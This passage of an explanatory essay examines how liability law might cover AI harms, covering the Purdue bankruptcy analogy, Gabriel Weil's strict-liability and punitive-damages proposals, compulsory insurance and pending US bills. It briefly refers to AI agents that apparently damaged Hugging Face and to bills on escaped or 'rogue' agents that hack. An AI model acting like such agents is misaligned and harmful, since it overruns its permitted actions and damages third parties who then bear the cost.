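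Bankruptcy can help victims, because it stops the first few claimants from taking everything. In Purdue's bankruptcy, the Sacklers offered what became about $6 billion in return for protection from all future civil suits over opioids, including suits by people who had not agreed to the deal. In June 2024 the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that bankruptcy law does not allow a court to give that protection to people who have not gone bankrupt.

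Victims got a somewhat better offer, although the dissenters had warned that they might end up with nothing. In November 2025, 29 years after OxyContin went on sale, a bankruptcy judge approved a plan worth about $7.4 billion, of which the Sacklers will pay $6.5 billion to $7 billion over 15 years. Claimants who refuse the deal can still sue the Sacklers. Most of the money goes to governments for treatment and prevention. About $865 million is for individuals, many of whom will receive between $8,000 and $16,000 before legal fees if they can still find proof of their prescriptions.

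In the wider opioid litigation, drug distributors, pharmacies and manufacturers other than Purdue have agreed to pay more than $50 billion. Many of them could afford it because they had large businesses besides opioids, as Google and Meta have besides AI. OpenAI and Anthropic are closer to Purdue, except that they spend their money on computing power instead of paying it to their owners. Victims who won a judgment after a disaster would be collecting from a company with long-term contracts to pay and chips that lose value every year. Its shares might be worth hundreds of billions of dollars before the disaster and very little after it.

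### Damages for a disaster that has not happened

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, the law professor Gabriel Weil argues that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes after which compensation would not be feasible, because the company may be bankrupt or there may be no working courts. He therefore wants courts to make developers pay for that risk in advance, when a smaller accident reveals it.

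He would apply strict liability to harm from advanced AI, allow punitive damages when a small harm was related to a much larger one that the company could never pay for, and require developers to carry liability insurance. He bases the strict liability on the rule for abnormally dangerous activities. *Your AI Breaks It? You Buy It* compares frontier AI to blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger.

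The punitive damages are the new part. Suppose, for example, that a developer can pay at most $100 billion, and that one of its projects has a one in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe that does $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $1 billion, but the developer's expected liability is only $100 million, because it can pay no more than a tenth of the damage. Its expected liability would be the same if the catastrophe were ten times as bad, so liability gives it no added reason to be careful about harm beyond what it can pay.

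Suppose the same weakness in the project also has a one in ten chance of causing a small accident, with $50 million of damage. Ordinary compensation would add $5 million to the developer's expected costs. To make up the missing $900 million, a court would have to add $9 billion in punitive damages if the small accident happened.

| | Ordinary damages | With punitive damages |
|---|---|---|
| Expected payment for the catastrophe | $100 million | $100 million |
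| Expected payment for the small accident | $5 million | $905 million |
| Saving from a $300 million safeguard that halves both risks | $52.5 million | $502.5 million |
| Does the developer buy it? | No | Yes |

The method works only if small accidents are common enough. If the chance of one were 0.5% instead of 10%, the award would have to be $180 billion, which the developer could not pay either. In general, the chance of a small accident divided by the chance of the catastrophe must be at least the unpaid harm from the catastrophe divided by what the company can pay. For a harm of $1 trillion and a company with $100 billion, that ratio is nine. For a harm of $10 trillion, it is 99.

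Weil accepts this limit. Replying to readers of his summary, *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, he wrote that the expectation of liability is unlikely to deter developers enough if they expect few warning accidents. Making several companies share the cost would not help much either, he wrote, because it would increase the amount they could pay by less than a factor of ten. He did not know of a politically realistic policy that would do much about dangers that arrive without warning.

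A harder problem arises when the developer can cheaply prevent the small accident without making the catastrophe less likely. In the example, suppose a $50 million patch does this and saves the developer $905 million. Adding the $300 million safeguard would then save only another $50 million, so the developer never adds it. The damages would have prevented an accident that could have served as a warning, without reducing the larger danger. Weil proposes tying the award to how far the measures that would have prevented the small accident would also have reduced the larger risk. If the patch was the obvious remedy, the court would award no punitive damages, because the patch does nothing about the catastrophe. This avoids rewarding the wrong precaution, but it also leaves the catastrophe undeterred.

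A court would also have to put numbers on all this. Expert witnesses for the two sides could differ a hundredfold on the chance of a catastrophe, and the award would vary by as much. Weil admits that the formula needs technical work from AI researchers. Juries already estimate things that nobody can observe, such as what a child who died would have earned, but they have statistics for those.

American law is against Weil's proposal for now. He concedes that courts are unlikely to drop, for AI alone, the rule that punitive damages require malice or recklessness. The Supreme Court ruled in 2003 that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional, and the award in the example is 180 times the compensation. In 2007 it ruled that a jury may not punish a company for harm to people outside the case. Weil has one helpful precedent, from 1993, when the Court upheld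 $10 million in punitive damages on $19,000 of actual loss, partly because the scheme could have cost the victim millions. A statute that set out the formula beforehand would answer the objection that the company had no fair notice, but it would not overcome the 2007 ruling.

Someone also has to sue. Slabe thinks Weil's strict liability would have covered whatever damage the agents did in July, and notes that outsiders can't tell whether Hugging Face recovered its losses privately. Weil's punitive damages would give Hugging Face more reason to sue, since few businesses would give up a claim worth billions to stay on good terms with OpenAI. But OpenAI would also offer a lot of money to settle quietly, and awards that large would encourage concealment, as very large fines do.

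Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung argued in *Lawfare* in 2024 that tort law should mostly fill gaps until regulation arrives. Weil (2024) disagreed in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, arguing that liability deals directly with the main problem, that developers impose risks on others without paying for them. Steven Shavell's work supports each side in part. He argued that liability works better than regulation when companies know more about their risks than officials do, and worse when they can't pay for the harm or are likely to escape a suit. Developers do know more than any regulator, but they also meet both conditions under which liability works worse. For harm that a company could pay for, Weil's strict liability looks like a clear improvement. For catastrophes, his scheme depends on an early accident, a willing plaintiff and a believable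 estimate, while a regulator that can stop a dangerous test needs none of them.

### Insurance

Compulsory insurance gives insurers a financial stake in a developer's safety. Under Weil's plan, a developer could train or release a powerful model only after persuading an insurer to cover it at an affordable price, and the required cover would grow with the model's dangerous abilities. He thinks this would help most where a company's leaders don't believe in the risk, because an insurer that did could require safeguards, as factory insurers require sprinklers.

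Some insurers are moving to exclude harm from AI from their policies. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for much of the American industry, introduced optional exclusions for harm from generative AI in January 2026, and the insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted one that covers almost any use of AI. Insurers don't have years of past claims to set prices from, and they fear that one fault in a widely used model could produce thousands of claims on the same day. The *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had obtained cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks, though some people familiar with the policy gave a lower figure. The higher figure is a fifth of what Anthropic agreed to pay for pirating books.

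An insurance requirement could therefore work as a ban if no insurer would sell the policy. A legislature could avoid this by copying the liability rules for nuclear power. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, the operator of a large American reactor must buy $500 million of private insurance for its site. If an accident costs more, all the operators contribute to a pool of about $16 billion. Liability is capped at the total of the two unless Congress decides otherwise.

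Such a pool would give Google and Meta a reason to care how OpenAI runs its tests, because they would help pay for an accident. But a cap on liability leaves the worst outcomes uncovered, as bankruptcy does. Insurance also couldn't cover Weil's punitive damages in California and several other states, which don't allow companies to insure against them. Unless legislatures changed that rule, insurers would have no reason to worry about the largest awards.

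### Bills that would widen or narrow liability

Members of Congress have proposed changes in both directions, and none had become law by early December 2026.

| Proposal | Effect on claims | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act (Senators Durbin and Hawley, 2025) | Treats AI systems as products and creates a federal claim for defects | Introduced |
| Hawley and Murphy bill (2026) | Civil and criminal liability when AI agents hack | Introduced |
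| CLAIM Act (Representative Trahan, 2026) | Easier suits by people who never used the product | Draft |
| Federal duty of care (2026) | Developers would have to take reasonable steps to prevent harm | Under discussion in September |
| RISE Act (Senator Lummis, 2025) | Protects developers from suits when professionals use their systems, if they publish documentation | Introduced |

The AI LEAD Act would help the bereaved families most. It would establish that an AI system is a product, and would restrict contract terms that waive users' rights or limit where they can sue. It would do less for people harmed by an escaped agent, who may not be able to identify a defect in anything the developer sold.

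The two bills from the autumn of 2026 address that case. Hawley and Murphy's bill covers operators of AI agents as well as developers (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). Trahan's draft, the CLAIM Act, would make it easier for third parties to sue (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). It comes closest to Weil's first proposal because it would hold developers liable even if they had been careful. Neither bill would do much about harm that exceeds what a developer can pay.

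Enforcing the duty of care would depend more on the government than on victims. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reported that senators were considering letting the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps. If the final text let private claimants rely on the same duty, they would no longer have to argue over whether one existed. If only the secretary could enforce the duty, an administration could choose not to.

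These proposals face strong opposition. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) describes Hawley as at odds with much of his party and with the White House. Any bill not passed by 3 January 2027, when the current Congress ends, will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

In 2026, OpenAI supported an Illinois bill, SB 3444, that would have protected developers from liability for disasters with at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. A developer would have qualified if it had published safety reports and had not caused the disaster intentionally or recklessly. The bill would therefore have removed liability for ordinary carelessness in the cases where Weil thinks that liability is already too small. Illinois enacted its audit law instead.

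The larger threat to victims' claims may be a federal law that overrides state law. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill. In December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court, and in March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override many of them. Its proposal would also stop states from penalising developers for crimes other people commit with their models.

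How much victims would lose depends on the details of a federal override. Negligence and product liability are mostly state law, made by state judges, and override proposals have usually exempted laws that apply to everyone. The Raines' ordinary claims would probably survive such a law. California's rule that stops defendants from blaming the AI might not, because it applies only to AI. If Congress overrode state injury law without creating a federal claim in its place, most victims would have no law to sue under.
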